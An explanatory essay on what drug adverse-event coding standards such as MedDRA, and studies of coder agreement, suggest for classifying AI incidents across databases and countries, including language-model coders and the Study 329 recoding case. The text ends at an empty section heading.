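# What drug adverse event coding standards teach about cross-border AI incident taxonomies

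## How drug reactions and AI incidents are reported and coded

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so after a medicine goes on sale regulators depend mainly on spontaneous reporting, in which a patient, doctor or pharmacist notices a problem, suspects the medicine, and tells the national authority or the manufacturer. A single report rarely establishes whether a medicine caused an event, so regulators pool the reports in large databases and search them for signals. A signal is information that suggests a possible new link between a medicine and an event and is strong enough to deserve investigation. Regulators must find every report of the same event, even when thousands of people have described it in their own words and in many languages. Most regulators use the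 same terminology for this, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA).

AI incident reporting is much younger than drug reaction reporting. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and some definitions also include events that nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term" in 2024. Researchers have since built public collections of incidents and several taxonomies for them. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories with rules for assigning them.

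### From a patient's words to the pooled databases

Someone in Norway reported "Itching on palms, soles of feet and on the chest. No rash" after taking a medicine. Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025) used this report from the Norwegian registry in their study of how coders work, *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*. The reporter's own words are called the verbatim. A coder reads them, enters the report in the registry and chooses standard terms for the medicine and the event. At the time of the study, 33 people in the Norwegian public sector did this work: 20 at regional medicines information centres, eight at the national medicines agency and five at the public health institute.

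Garmann and colleagues, in consultation with a MedDRA trainer, settled on one term as the reference answer for the itching complaint, Pruritus, the medical name for itching. Coders combine body sites that lead to the same term, so the three sites count as one event, and the absence of a rash gets no code. The sites and the absence of a rash are recorded only in the verbatim. Other complaints need several terms. One reporter felt down and moody after starting a migraine medicine, was tired despite enough sleep, and was worn out and short of energy. The reference answer for that complaint has five terms: depressed mood, somnolence, fatigue, asthenia (physical weakness) and mood swings.

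The result is a case report, one structured record of a suspected reaction in one patient. Regulators and companies exchange case reports in E2B, an electronic format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the body of regulators and drug companies that also owns MedDRA. The ICH (2013) guide to the format provides separate fields for the reporter's words in the original language, an English translation of them, and the MedDRA version used for the code. ICH advises coders to pick the term closest to what the reporter said, even when nothing in MedDRA matches exactly. The code is sent as a number. Under the ICH (2016) edition, senders also use MedDRA codes for the patient's medical history and cause of death, and they may use only one MedDRA version in a report. If a sender fills in both the reporter's words and the code, a later reader can check one against the other.

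In Europe, reports then go to EudraVigilance, the database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the European Economic Area. According to EMA, national authorities and pharmaceutical companies submit them electronically. A single country may have too few reports to detect a rare reaction. Latvia's State Agency of Medicines recorded only 477 in 2025 across every medicine in use, 196 of them serious, according to its *Statistics of adverse drug reaction reports*. It sent them all to EudraVigilance, which received nearly 1.8 million others that year.

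EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases in the whole database. There are more reports than cases because each follow-up to an initial report counts as a separate report. In 2025, EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains VigiBase, the worldwide database of adverse drug reaction reports, for the drug monitoring programme of the World Health Organization (WHO). The database dates from 1968 and has more than 160 contributing countries, according to the profile *VigiBase* (2026). EU reports have been regularly forwarded from EudraVigilance to VigiBase since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. The same report can therefore appear in a national registry,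 EudraVigilance and VigiBase.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). According to FDA, the system's structure follows E2B and its event terms come from MedDRA. FAERS is now part of a wider platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026) dates the launch to 11 March 2026. Until then, FDA says, it processed about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, covering products from vaccines to animal food. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Researchers still use the name FAERS for the drug reports.

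Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase and 26.3 million in FAERS at the end of 2025. After removing duplicates within each database, they found about 11.1 million reports that appeared in both, more than half of those left in FAERS. Adding the published totals would therefore count many patients twice. The researchers identified the overlap by matching reports on the drug, the MedDRA term for the event, the patient's age and sex, the region and several other fields. If the two databases had coded events in different vocabularies, the researchers would first have had to translate one into the other.

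Databases that share a coding vocabulary can still differ in who reports to them. Excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, consumers sent 53.4% of the FAERS reports with a known reporter type, and physicians sent 25.0%. In JADER, the Japanese database, physicians sent 70.5% and consumers 7.4%. Panajotovikj and Mestres warn that differences between the databases may come from the reporting systems, so they should not be read as differences in how often patients have a reaction.

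### How MedDRA arranges its terms

Before MedDRA, regulators and companies used several vocabularies at once. According to the *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) from MedDRA MSSO, which maintains the terminology, most European organisations combined a WHO list of reaction terms with the International Classification of Diseases. American organisations usually paired an FDA thesaurus with a US edition of that classification, and Japan had its own versions. A company that sold a medicine in all three regions had to convert its safety data from one list to another, and each conversion risked delay, data loss and distortion. ICH took up the problem in 1994, and MedDRA was first released in March 1999.

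MedDRA has five levels. The table shows the number of terms at each level in version 28.1 (September 2025), as listed by LIMSWiki, a wiki on laboratory informatics.

| Level | What a term at this level is | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | The broadest grouping, by body system, cause or purpose | 27 |
| High level group term | A group of related high level terms | 337 |
| High level term | A group of related preferred terms | 1,739 |
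| Preferred term | A single medical concept | 27,163 |
| Lowest level term | A wording that a coder can pick | 90,471 |

New versions of MedDRA appear on 1 March and 1 September each year, and translations into 23 languages follow two weeks later, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025). RegIntelHub, a newsletter on drug regulation, announced version 29.0 in March 2026, and version 29.1 was scheduled for 1 September.

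Coders choose lowest level terms, which sit at the bottom of the hierarchy. A lowest level term may be a synonym of the preferred term above it (Joint inflammation for Arthritis), a spelling variant (Diarrhea and Diarrhoea), or a more detailed description (Bruising of leg for Contusion). Each lowest level term belongs to exactly one preferred term, so two coders who choose different synonyms still record the same concept. Analysts usually count preferred terms. TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)* explains that staff at Australia's regulator assign the terms before a report enters the national database, where the public sees the reaction as a preferred term.

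The terminology also keeps vague, outdated and misspelled wordings but flags them as "non-current", so that old reports remain searchable while coders avoid those wordings in new ones. Counts of active wordings are therefore lower than the full total. Garmann and colleagues report more than 78,000 active wordings for version 26.1.

Influenza is a viral infection that affects the airways, so MedDRA places the preferred term Influenza in two organ classes, "Infections and infestations" and "Respiratory, thoracic and mediastinal disorders". Analysts looking for either infections or respiratory harm can then find it. The coder picks only the lowest level term, and links already built by MedDRA's maintainers determine everything above it. A preferred term may belong to as many organ classes as make medical sense, but it can reach each class by only one route.

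A preferred term can belong to several of the 27 classes, which would cause double counting in tables that cover them all. Each term therefore has one primary class, and these tables show it only there. For most diseases and symptoms, the primary class is the one for the part of the body where the problem appears. MedDRA MSSO lists congenital conditions, tumours and infections as the three exceptions, each with its own primary class. The designers wanted routine tables to show all infections together so that clusters would be easier to notice. Influenza therefore has Infections and infestations as its primary class and the respiratory class as a secondary one.

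One gap in the scheme is that terms in the class Investigations, which covers test results, have no second parent in any other class. A report of raised liver enzymes sits only in Investigations, so an analyst who searched only the class for liver and bile disorders would miss it. Standardised queries address this problem. Each is a ready-made set of preferred terms for one medical condition, and it can include signs, symptoms, diagnoses and test results from any class. The analyst runs the query against the database to retrieve every case report that may concern the condition. Users can choose a narrow search, which returns fewer irrelevant reports, or a broad one, which misses fewer relevant reports. O'Hare and colleagues mention a query for embolic and thrombotic events that safety staff have used to find blood clots in connection with COVID-19 and its vaccines. LIMSWiki lists 110 such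 queries as of version 25.1.

Every term has an eight-digit number. The first codes ran in alphabetical order from 10000001, and each new term receives the next number. The digits do not indicate the term's level or organ class. The number identifies the concept, whatever the language of the label. For example, a list that EMA publishes in English and French shows the class Cardiac disorders beside *Affections cardiaques*. A coder in Paris who selects the French label and a coder in London who selects the English one transmit the same number, and the receiving agency can display it in any language for which a translation exists.

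Numeric codes do not entirely remove the need for translation. MedDRA MSSO acknowledges that some lowest level terms are colloquial or specific to one culture and may have no unique equivalent elsewhere. The Norwegian coders whom Garmann and colleagues studied used the English edition, so they had to rely on their own understanding of both languages to code a complaint in Norwegian.

MedDRA covers what happened to the patient, along with medication errors and some product faults. It has no general terms for an event's severity or frequency, no terms for the patient's age or sex, and no list of medicines. E2B provides other fields for most of that information. MedDRA MSSO says the terminology is not a taxonomy in the strict sense, since a term at a given level may be much more specific in one organ class than in another. The maintainers accept some inconsistency because they want terms that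 reflect medical practice and that people in different cultures will interpret alike.

### Public records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable news media for accounts of harm. The AI Incident Tracker, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts incidents into the Repository's categories. Public collections like these draw mostly on news reports and other public disclosures.

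The journalist decides what goes into a news story, which, unlike a case report, has no set fields for the model version, the number of people affected or what the user had asked the system to do. The person harmed may never have reported anything. Developers and operators have more detail because they automatically filter their systems' inputs and outputs and review logs afterwards. But Sidhu and colleagues find no standard classification for comparing companies' records, and no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

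The collections also differ in which events they include. AIID includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine but the patient notices the mistake in time, the event qualifies for AIID but doesn't meet the OECD definition. Laws cover a narrower range of events still. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires companies to report only a "serious incident", as the Act defines it.

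Pharmacovigilance counts a suspected reaction in one patient as one case, however many follow-up reports arrive. AI incident reporting has no agreed unit of counting. If a hiring system wrongly rejects a thousand applicants, one database might record a single incident and another might record several, as separate employers come to light. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Until the databases agree on how to count incidents, nobody can compare their totals the way Panajotovikj and Mestres compared VigiBase with FAERS.

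### What the AI taxonomies classify

The main AI incident taxonomies describe either the harm or its cause. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, built one that describes harm. It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that could still occur. Analysts then assign a category such as physical health or safety, financial loss, or violation of human rights.

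Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a technical scheme in which an analyst records what the system was for, which technology it used, and which technical fault made it misbehave. Unlike MedDRA codes, each GMF label also carries a confidence mark, "known" or "potential", because outsiders often cannot be sure about the technology or the fault.

The MIT AI Risk Repository supplies two more taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy records who or what caused the event, whether the cause was intentional, and when it arose. Its domain taxonomy sorts events by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and Sidhu and colleagues group it with the taxonomies of harm. Both were designed to classify risks, but the AI Incident Tracker applies them to events that have already happened.

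In an invented case, a face recognition system matches a shopper to a photograph of a thief, and police arrest the wrong person. Under GMF, the goal is face recognition, the method is probably a neural network, and the fault may be distributional bias, where the training data represented some groups of people poorly. An analyst without access to the system would mark that fault as "potential". Under the CSET scheme, the entry would concern a harm that has occurred, most likely a violation of human rights. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, the cause would be an AI system, the intent unintentional, and the timing after deployment. These descriptions can all be correct, but none of them names the event, a mistaken arrest, in the way that the term Pruritus names the itching in the Norwegian report.

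Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist, since each captures a different side of an incident. They also argue that conflicting definitions cause friction, because definitions determine who must report what, and that governments will eventually have to reconcile them. Drug safety practice partly supports their view. VigiBase uses one vocabulary for medicines, WHODrug, and another for events, MedDRA. Because MedDRA lists Influenza in two places, analysts with different interests can group the same reports differently.

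VigiBase applies its two vocabularies across the whole database, and a coder's single choice determines both placements of Influenza. AIID hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the full database. A search by category therefore misses incidents that no analyst has labelled.

Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 distinct preferred terms across VigiBase, FAERS, JADER and the US vaccine database VAERS. Of these, 9,496 occur in all four databases and only 985 occur in a single one. Nobody can yet compile such a list for AI incidents, because AI incident reports lack the kind of shared event vocabulary that drug reports use.

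## Experiments in which several coders code the same report

A shared vocabulary makes reports comparable only if different coders choose the same terms for the same event. Some researchers have tested this by giving several people the same verbatim description to code, and others by asking an expert to check codes that someone else assigned. The share of codes they judged wrong ranges from under 3% to 64%. Much of that variation comes from differences in which reports the researchers picked and what they counted as a match.

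### The Norwegian coding survey

Garmann and colleagues sent 11 verbatims from the Norwegian registry to the country's 33 public-sector coders, and 26 took part. Most were pharmacists, and 12 had worked with MedDRA for more than five years. They typed their answers without a list of suggestions and rated each task from 1 (easy) to 4 (very difficult).

The researchers wanted ambiguous verbatims, so they listed features that often lead coders to different answers and searched reports from 2018 to 2020 for examples. The itching complaint served as an easy baseline. They kept a twelfth verbatim, about a patient with daily headaches, purple lumps on the chest and a spot that resembled skin cancer, for discussion only because they could not agree on a reference answer.

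Of the 286 answers, 103 (36%) matched the reference exactly at the level of preferred terms. In 30% of answers, the coder replaced part of the reference with one different term, which the researchers call a substitution. Another 18% lacked one or more terms without a replacement, and 6% contained the full reference plus something unnecessary. The remaining tenth deviated in less common ways.

Coders did much better when a complaint needed only one term. On the three tasks with a single reference term, 65 of 78 answers contained it (83%). On the eight tasks that needed three to five terms, 54 of 208 answers contained the full set (26%). Garmann and colleagues saw no steady decline as the number of terms rose from three to five, and they think the kind of information in the verbatim mattered more than the amount.

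The coders could not predict where they would disagree. They rated "water in the body", with swelling on the cheeks, around the eyes and in the hands, as the easiest complaint, but no more than three of them gave the same answer. They found the complaint about moodiness and tiredness as easy as the itching, but only three answers contained all five of its reference terms. An agency that double-checked only the reports its coders found difficult would have missed both of these.

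Many of the substitutions were small. Of the 152 substituted terms, 100 shared a high level term with the reference, as Hypotension does with Procedural hypotension. Another 36 were in the same organ class, and 16 were in a different one. But two terms can share a high level term without having similar meanings. Ten coders recorded lower abdominal pain as abdominal pain, and two recorded it as upper abdominal pain, which can indicate a quite different condition.

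### A complaint about "low metabolism"

One verbatim, in English translation, was "Worsening of low metabolism with increase in anti TPO". Anti-TPO is an antibody against an enzyme in the thyroid gland. The reference answer had three terms: Hypometabolism, Anti-thyroid antibody increased, and Condition aggravated. The third term follows a MedDRA guideline that coders should record an existing condition and its worsening separately.

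None of the 26 coders chose Hypometabolism. Twenty chose Hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid), four chose something else, such as Thyroiditis, and two left the concept out. Fifteen coders gave the same full answer, one of the highest levels of agreement in the survey, but all 15 answers counted as inconsistent with the reference.

The Norwegian phrase was *lavt stoffskifte*. It literally means "low metabolism", but participants in the follow-up interviews explained that Norwegian patients and health professionals use it specifically for low thyroid function. Garmann and colleagues concede that the coders' answer was probably closer to what the reporter meant than the reference answer, which followed a literal translation. Without this task, the overall match rate would be 103 of 260, or 40%.

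### How the coders explained their choices

Eight of the coders joined focus groups about a month after the survey. They said they had no systematic way to turn lay language into medical terms, and that there was often no single solution everyone preferred. One coder found "high blood pressure" easy to code but "groggy" harder. In the survey, different coders had coded "moody" as Mood swings, Mood altered, Irritability or Affective disorder.

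The coders also had trouble finding English equivalents for Norwegian medical terms. They found many lowest level terms so similar that they struggled to choose between them, especially for events they rarely saw. All of them found skin symptoms particularly difficult. One participant said that some skin reactions end up in a "non-specific bag called rash". Another took "water in the body" to be the Norwegian way of saying oedema, although the reference answer used terms for swelling.

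The coders also disagreed about uncertain information. In one task, a patient had a brain haemorrhage after a fall or faint, and the reporter was "not sure if there was head trauma". The reference answer included the term Head injury, but only two of 26 answers contained all of its terms. Some participants thought coders should leave out anything uncertain. Others preferred to code it and correct it later, because they worried about losing something important.

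Some participants would consider coding the head injury if the suspected medicine could cause dizziness and falls. Others insisted that the coding should be the same for any medicine. MedDRA training separates coding from judging what caused the event, but some Norwegian officers do both jobs on the same report. Garmann and colleagues point out that a coder who leaves out an injury that happened loses information, while one who includes an injury that did not happen adds a false event. They suggest that organisations decide which error they prefer instead of leaving the choice to each coder.

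### Why other studies found different error rates

In *Experience using MedDRA for global events coding in HIV clinical trials*, Tonéatti, Saïdi and colleagues (2006) tested MedDRA on hundreds of events from two trials. According to Garmann and colleagues, two trained coders coded the events, and a coding committee found 12% of their coding inaccurate. In *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information*, Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues (2018) had an FDA expert check codes from PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients track their health. In *Quality of MedDRA® Coding*, Kralova, Wilson and colleagues (2023) audited VigiBase reports of medication errors with COVID-19 vaccines. In *The Utility of Different Data Standards to Document Adverse Drug Event Symptoms*, Chan, Small and colleagues (2021) compared how a pharmacist and a pharmacy student independently coded events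 from Canadian hospitals.

| Study | What people coded | What counted as a match | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmann and colleagues | 11 verbatims, mostly chosen for ambiguity | The same full set of preferred terms as the reference | 36% |
| Tonéatti and colleagues | Events in HIV trials | A committee found the code accurate | 88% |
| Brajovic and colleagues | 3,234 entries by patients | An FDA expert found the code appropriate | 97% |
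| Kralova and colleagues | 982 descriptions of vaccine medication errors | Two experts found the lowest level terms correct and complete | 49% |
| Chan and colleagues | 673 drug events diagnosed in hospital | Both coders put the same preferred term first | 59% |
| Chan and colleagues | The same 673 events | The coders shared at least one of up to four terms | 100% |

The Norwegian result is low partly because the researchers sought out hard cases, and they warn that it does not represent everyday coding in Norway. Conditions were more favourable in the HIV trials, where the investigators who described the events were given written guidelines and the coders had training and coding rules. Even so, Tonéatti and colleagues attributed most of the coders' difficulties to the investigators' imprecise wording and to how specific MedDRA's terms are. Unlike the Norwegian coders, these coders made more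 mistakes on wordings they had rated as difficult.

PatientsLikeMe had advantages that a drug registry often lacks. Its search box suggested existing entries as patients typed, and its staff could message patients to ask what they meant. Brajovic and colleagues excluded 95 entries because the FDA expert could not judge them without those messages. One was "hose hurts my ears", which staff had coded as Skin irritation for a patient on supplemental oxygen. Medical professionals at the company chose the MedDRA codes, so the 97% does not measure how well patients would code their own symptoms.

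The FDA expert also judged existing codes, and it is easier to accept a reasonable code than to choose the same one independently. For "drop foot from surgery", the company had used Foot drop. The expert called this acceptable but recommended a more specific term for nerve damage after an operation. Garmann and colleagues would have counted the same difference as a substitution.

Kralova and colleagues applied a stricter test. One centre had coded "Expired vaccine used" as Vaccination error, although MedDRA has a lowest level term with those exact words. Of the 499 inadequate codings they found, 270 had the wrong preferred term, 168 had the wrong lowest level term, and 61 did not correctly split the description into several terms. A wrong lowest level term can still lead to the right preferred term. If all 168 did, the error rate at the level of preferred terms would be 34% rather than 51%.

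A study that scores only preferred terms can also miss lost detail. In one Norwegian task, about a patient with kidney cancer, 25 of 26 coders chose the right preferred term, but only 16 recorded that the cancer had spread, a detail that appears only in the lowest level term.

The two results from Chan and colleagues come from the same coders and events, so the gap between 59% and 100% is due entirely to the scoring rule. The stricter rule penalises coders who list the same terms in a different order. Under the looser rule, two coders count as agreeing even if they share one term and differ on three others.

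### Errors that begin with translation

The vaccine audit started with 1,500 descriptions, but the experts could not assess 518 of them. Of these, 219 had no text. The others had problems such as text in a foreign language, and some may well have had correct codes. An auditor who checks coding across countries therefore needs to read the language of each report or have a reliable translation.

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) describes a test in which a language model translated drug safety reports. Human experts found errors in the adverse events in 66% of the translations and in the drug names in 59%. They scored 12.6% of the translations as having significant errors that affected the interpretation. Language models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the type of error still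 matters, because a coder who sees only the English text may be unable to tell that the translator changed the event.

Coders can avoid this step by working in the reporter's language with a translated edition of MedDRA. Someone must still match a patient's phrase to a dictionary term, and researchers have begun to automate this matching for languages other than English.

### Language models as MedDRA coders

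Most of these systems work in two steps. First, an embedding model converts phrases into lists of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system uses these numbers to find the MedDRA terms closest to the reporter's wording, and a language model or a human coder then chooses among these terms.

*Improving MedDRA/J Coding Accuracy with a Fine-Tuned Text Embedding Model* (2025) deals with the first step in Japanese. Existing search tools for the Japanese edition find exact and partial matches but handle paraphrases and colloquial expressions poorly. The researchers used a company database of 71,813 pairs of expressions and lowest level terms to build a better search tool, which ranks likely terms and leaves the choice to the coder.

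Christof, Zeidi and colleagues (2025), in *MedLinkDE*, automated both steps for German. They tested their system on about 200 phrases from reaction reports that patients and health professionals had sent to the Paul Ehrlich Institute, which monitors vaccines and other biological medicines in Germany. They removed any phrase identical to a MedDRA term, since those are trivial to match. A program that compared only spelling found the right preferred term for 11% of the phrases, and an embedding model trained on real reports found it for 60%. They then gave Qwen2.5-14B, a small language model from 2024, the 100 closest terms and a condensed version of the MedDRA coding guidelines. The combined system got 75% right.

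Most of the model's errors were terms that the researchers thought were close enough to the right one to count as partly correct. In other cases, its term added details that the reporter had not mentioned, or made the reaction sound milder or more severe. Simpler instructions without the guidelines gave almost the same score, but the test was too small to detect a difference of a few points between methods. Christof and colleagues estimate that they would need about 2,000 phrases to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points.

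A newer model did better in English. In *AskGLP1*, Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and WebMD reviews about semaglutide, tirzepatide and related drugs for diabetes and weight loss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose a MedDRA term for each side effect from 10 candidates, or none if nothing fitted. It agreed with the human reference on 96 of 100 side effects. The human annotators chose from the same 10 candidates, so it did not count as an error when the right term was missing from the list. The model scored 89 of 100 on the reasons people gave for taking a drug, or 81 when the researchers counted missing terms as errors.

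The 75% result in German and the 96% result in English came from tests that used different models, kinds of text and scoring rules, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of language. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give one model the same complaints in both languages.

Each phrase in both tests received only one code. The Norwegian coders had most trouble with complaints that needed several codes, and both people and software also found these harder in the English study. GPT-6 Luna had to identify the side effects in each post before choosing MedDRA terms. On Reddit, it found 78% of the side effects in the human reference, and 88% of the ones it listed were correct. Two human annotators did not agree closely at this stage either, and their lists had an overlap score (F1) of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical lists.

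Software is not perfectly consistent either. When Xue and colleagues ran the same coding step twice on 1,000 wordings, the results differed for 3.2%. A team that uses one model for all its coding avoids differences between human coders, but any systematic mistake by the model affects every report.

### Testing agreement on AI incident taxonomies

Human annotators have labelled only part of the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a language-model tool by Mylius and Bernardi has classified every incident under the MIT causal and domain taxonomies. Analysts can now search all the incidents by category, but to trust the results they need to know how often another annotator or model would have chosen the same label.

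Agreement rates from drug coding are a poor guide to this, because the AI taxonomies have far fewer categories. Two people who pick at random from 27,000 preferred terms will almost never agree, whereas two people who choose between "harm occurred" and "harm could occur" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

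Suppose two annotators each mark 80% of incidents as harm that occurred. If they chose incidents at random at that rate, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An observed agreement of 84% would give a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The two people who coded side effects for Xue and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.86.

Some AI taxonomies also require annotators to judge cause, which MedDRA keeps out of coding. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, annotators must decide who or what caused the event. If police arrest the wrong person after a mistaken face recognition match, one annotator may name the AI system and another may name the officer who relied on it. Under GMF, annotators must identify the technical fault, which outsiders often have to guess. The Norwegian coders disagreed about whether a possible cause should influence their choice of terms,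 so annotators who must name the cause may well disagree more often.

An experiment could measure all of this by having several annotators independently apply the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes to the same news articles. A random sample of incidents would show how well they agree in ordinary cases, and a separate set of difficult incidents, followed by interviews, would help explain why they differ. Annotators should first state how many incidents the articles describe, since the databases have no agreed unit of counting. Researchers could then score agreement on the MIT domain taxonomy by both domain and subdomain. For GMF, they would need to score agreement on the fault separately from agreement on its confidence mark, because two annotators may name the same fault while only one considers it "known".

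To test the effect of translation, one group could read articles in the original language while another reads them in English. The researchers would also run the language-model classifier twice on the same articles and compare its output with each annotator's answer and with a panel's final answer. Comparing it only with the panel's answer could repeat what happened with *lavt stoffskifte*, where the coders were counted as wrong because the reference answer had missed the meaning.

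The size of the database limits which differences such an experiment could detect. Christof and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 2,000 phrases, but the database held only 1,200 incidents in the October 2025 count. Researchers could probably identify a classifier that performs much worse than human annotators, but they would struggle to rank two good classifiers.

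## Cases in which the choice of term hid or scattered a danger

Most of the substitutions in the Norwegian survey were small enough that an analyst searching a whole group of related terms would still have found the report. Sometimes, though, coders file an event under a term that nobody looking for the danger would search, or split similar events among several diagnoses. Two well-known examples concern suicidal behaviour in antidepressant trials. A third concerns vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), where analysts found a scattered pattern of symptoms, but later evidence did not support the vaccine as its cause.

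### Suicidal events under "emotional lability"

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in adolescents with major depression. Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001), in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, report that the 275 participants took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. No antidepressant was then labelled for use in teenagers in the United States. Brown University's press release, *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), presented the drug as safe and effective, and quoted the lead researcher, Martin Keller, calling the trial "the first substantial evidence" of such a treatment.

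The 2001 paper put suicidal thoughts and gestures under "emotional lability", a term for rapid changes of mood. The term was loosely accurate, since a suicidal teenager may well have unstable moods, but it also covers a teenager who cries easily. Someone who searched a table of side effects for suicide would not have found these cases.

New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data to make paroxetine look safe and effective for depressed children. *Restoring Study 329* (2015), by Joanna Le Noury and colleagues, reanalysed the trial in the BMJ more than a decade after the original paper, as part of an initiative to publish abandoned trials and correct misreported ones.

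The reanalysis depended on records that the company had kept. Trial staff fill in a form for each participant that contains much more detail than a published table. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, Le Noury's team had these forms for 34% of the 275 participants. The forms allowed the researchers to move some events from the vague original term, which the paper calls "mood lability", to the more serious category of suicidality. For the other participants, they had to rely on the company's reports and listings, so they could not check every code against the original form.

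They concluded that neither drug worked better than placebo and that both caused more harm. Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, reported that the harms included a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

The term was only part of the problem. The medical news site MDedge reports that earlier critics accused Keller and colleagues of introducing new outcome measures and playing down an unfavourable result. The critics also said the researchers had changed their position on whether suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric events were related to paroxetine. A more specific term would have made the suicidal events easier to find, but readers would still have had to judge the company's account of what caused them.

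### Blinded experts recode the antidepressant trials

Even with good coding, one trial was too small to settle whether antidepressants made young people suicidal. *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents* reports that a later review found events related to suicidal behaviour in 4.4% of patients on paroxetine and 2.1% of those on placebo. The odds of such an event were about twice as high on the drug (odds ratio 2.15), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 10.33, so the data were compatible with anything from about half the odds to ten times the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 930 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4.4% and 2.1%.

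FDA could reach such numbers by pooling trials from several companies, but only if the companies all meant the same thing by "suicidal event." One company might call a cut on the arm a suicide attempt, and another might call it an accidental injury. Pooling their labels would mix differences between drugs with differences in how the companies coded events.

The agency therefore turned to suicide researchers at Columbia University, led by Kelly Posner. Experts read a written account of each possible event without knowing which treatment the patient had received or how the company had labelled it. This prevented an expert who suspected that the drugs were dangerous from applying a stricter standard to patients who took them. The experts decided that some supposed suicide attempts were not suicidal and found suicidal behaviour in events that companies had filed under other labels.

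Their scheme, the Columbia Classification Algorithm for Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), separates what a person did from what the person intended. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* gives eight categories and says that a suicide attempt requires both self-harm and intent to die. The categories also include preparatory behaviour, suicidal thoughts, self-injury without suicidal intent, self-injury with unknown intent, and cases with too little information to classify. If several apply, the coder records the most severe.

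Suppose a boy swallows six of his mother's sleeping pills. Under C-CASA, a coder records a suicide attempt if the boy had at least some intent to die, and self-injury without suicidal intent if he wanted only to get his parents' attention. If he meant to die but his sister took the pills away before he swallowed any, the coder records a preparatory act. If the account doesn't indicate his intent, the coder can record it as unknown. A vocabulary with a single term for overdose would group several of these cases together.

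*Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor* describes agreement between C-CASA coders as excellent. These coders had a much easier task than the Norwegian coders because they needed only a few categories to answer one question.

FDA pooled the recoded events from 24 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents. About 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2% on placebo, and nobody died by suicide. In 2004 the agency required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The percentages were close to those in the international paroxetine trial, but the pooled data were large enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. An earlier analysis by FDA reviewer Andrew Mosholder, based on the companies' own labels, had also found a higher risk. The recoding mattered mainly because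 it answered the objection that inconsistent or biased labels had produced the result.

FDA later had companies search their trials of other drugs for suicidal events. *Suicidality and divalproex sodium* describes Abbott's search of 14 trials, with 2,319 patients, of a medicine used in epilepsy and other conditions. Abbott counted only events that occurred during blinded treatment, within one day of stopping it, or on the first day of a planned reduction in dose. Fixing this window in advance stopped analysts from deciding case by case whether a late event belonged in the count, although it could also exclude a delayed reaction.

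In 2010 FDA recommended that psychiatric trials routinely use an assessment that maps to C-CASA. Staff could then ask patients about intent during the trial instead of leaving experts to infer it from old accounts. Experts could still recode events from trials that had already ended, but only because the companies had kept those accounts as well as the codes. *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*, for example, applied the classification to trials of atomoxetine and methylphenidate run before the recommended rating scale was available.

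### Similar symptoms under different diagnoses

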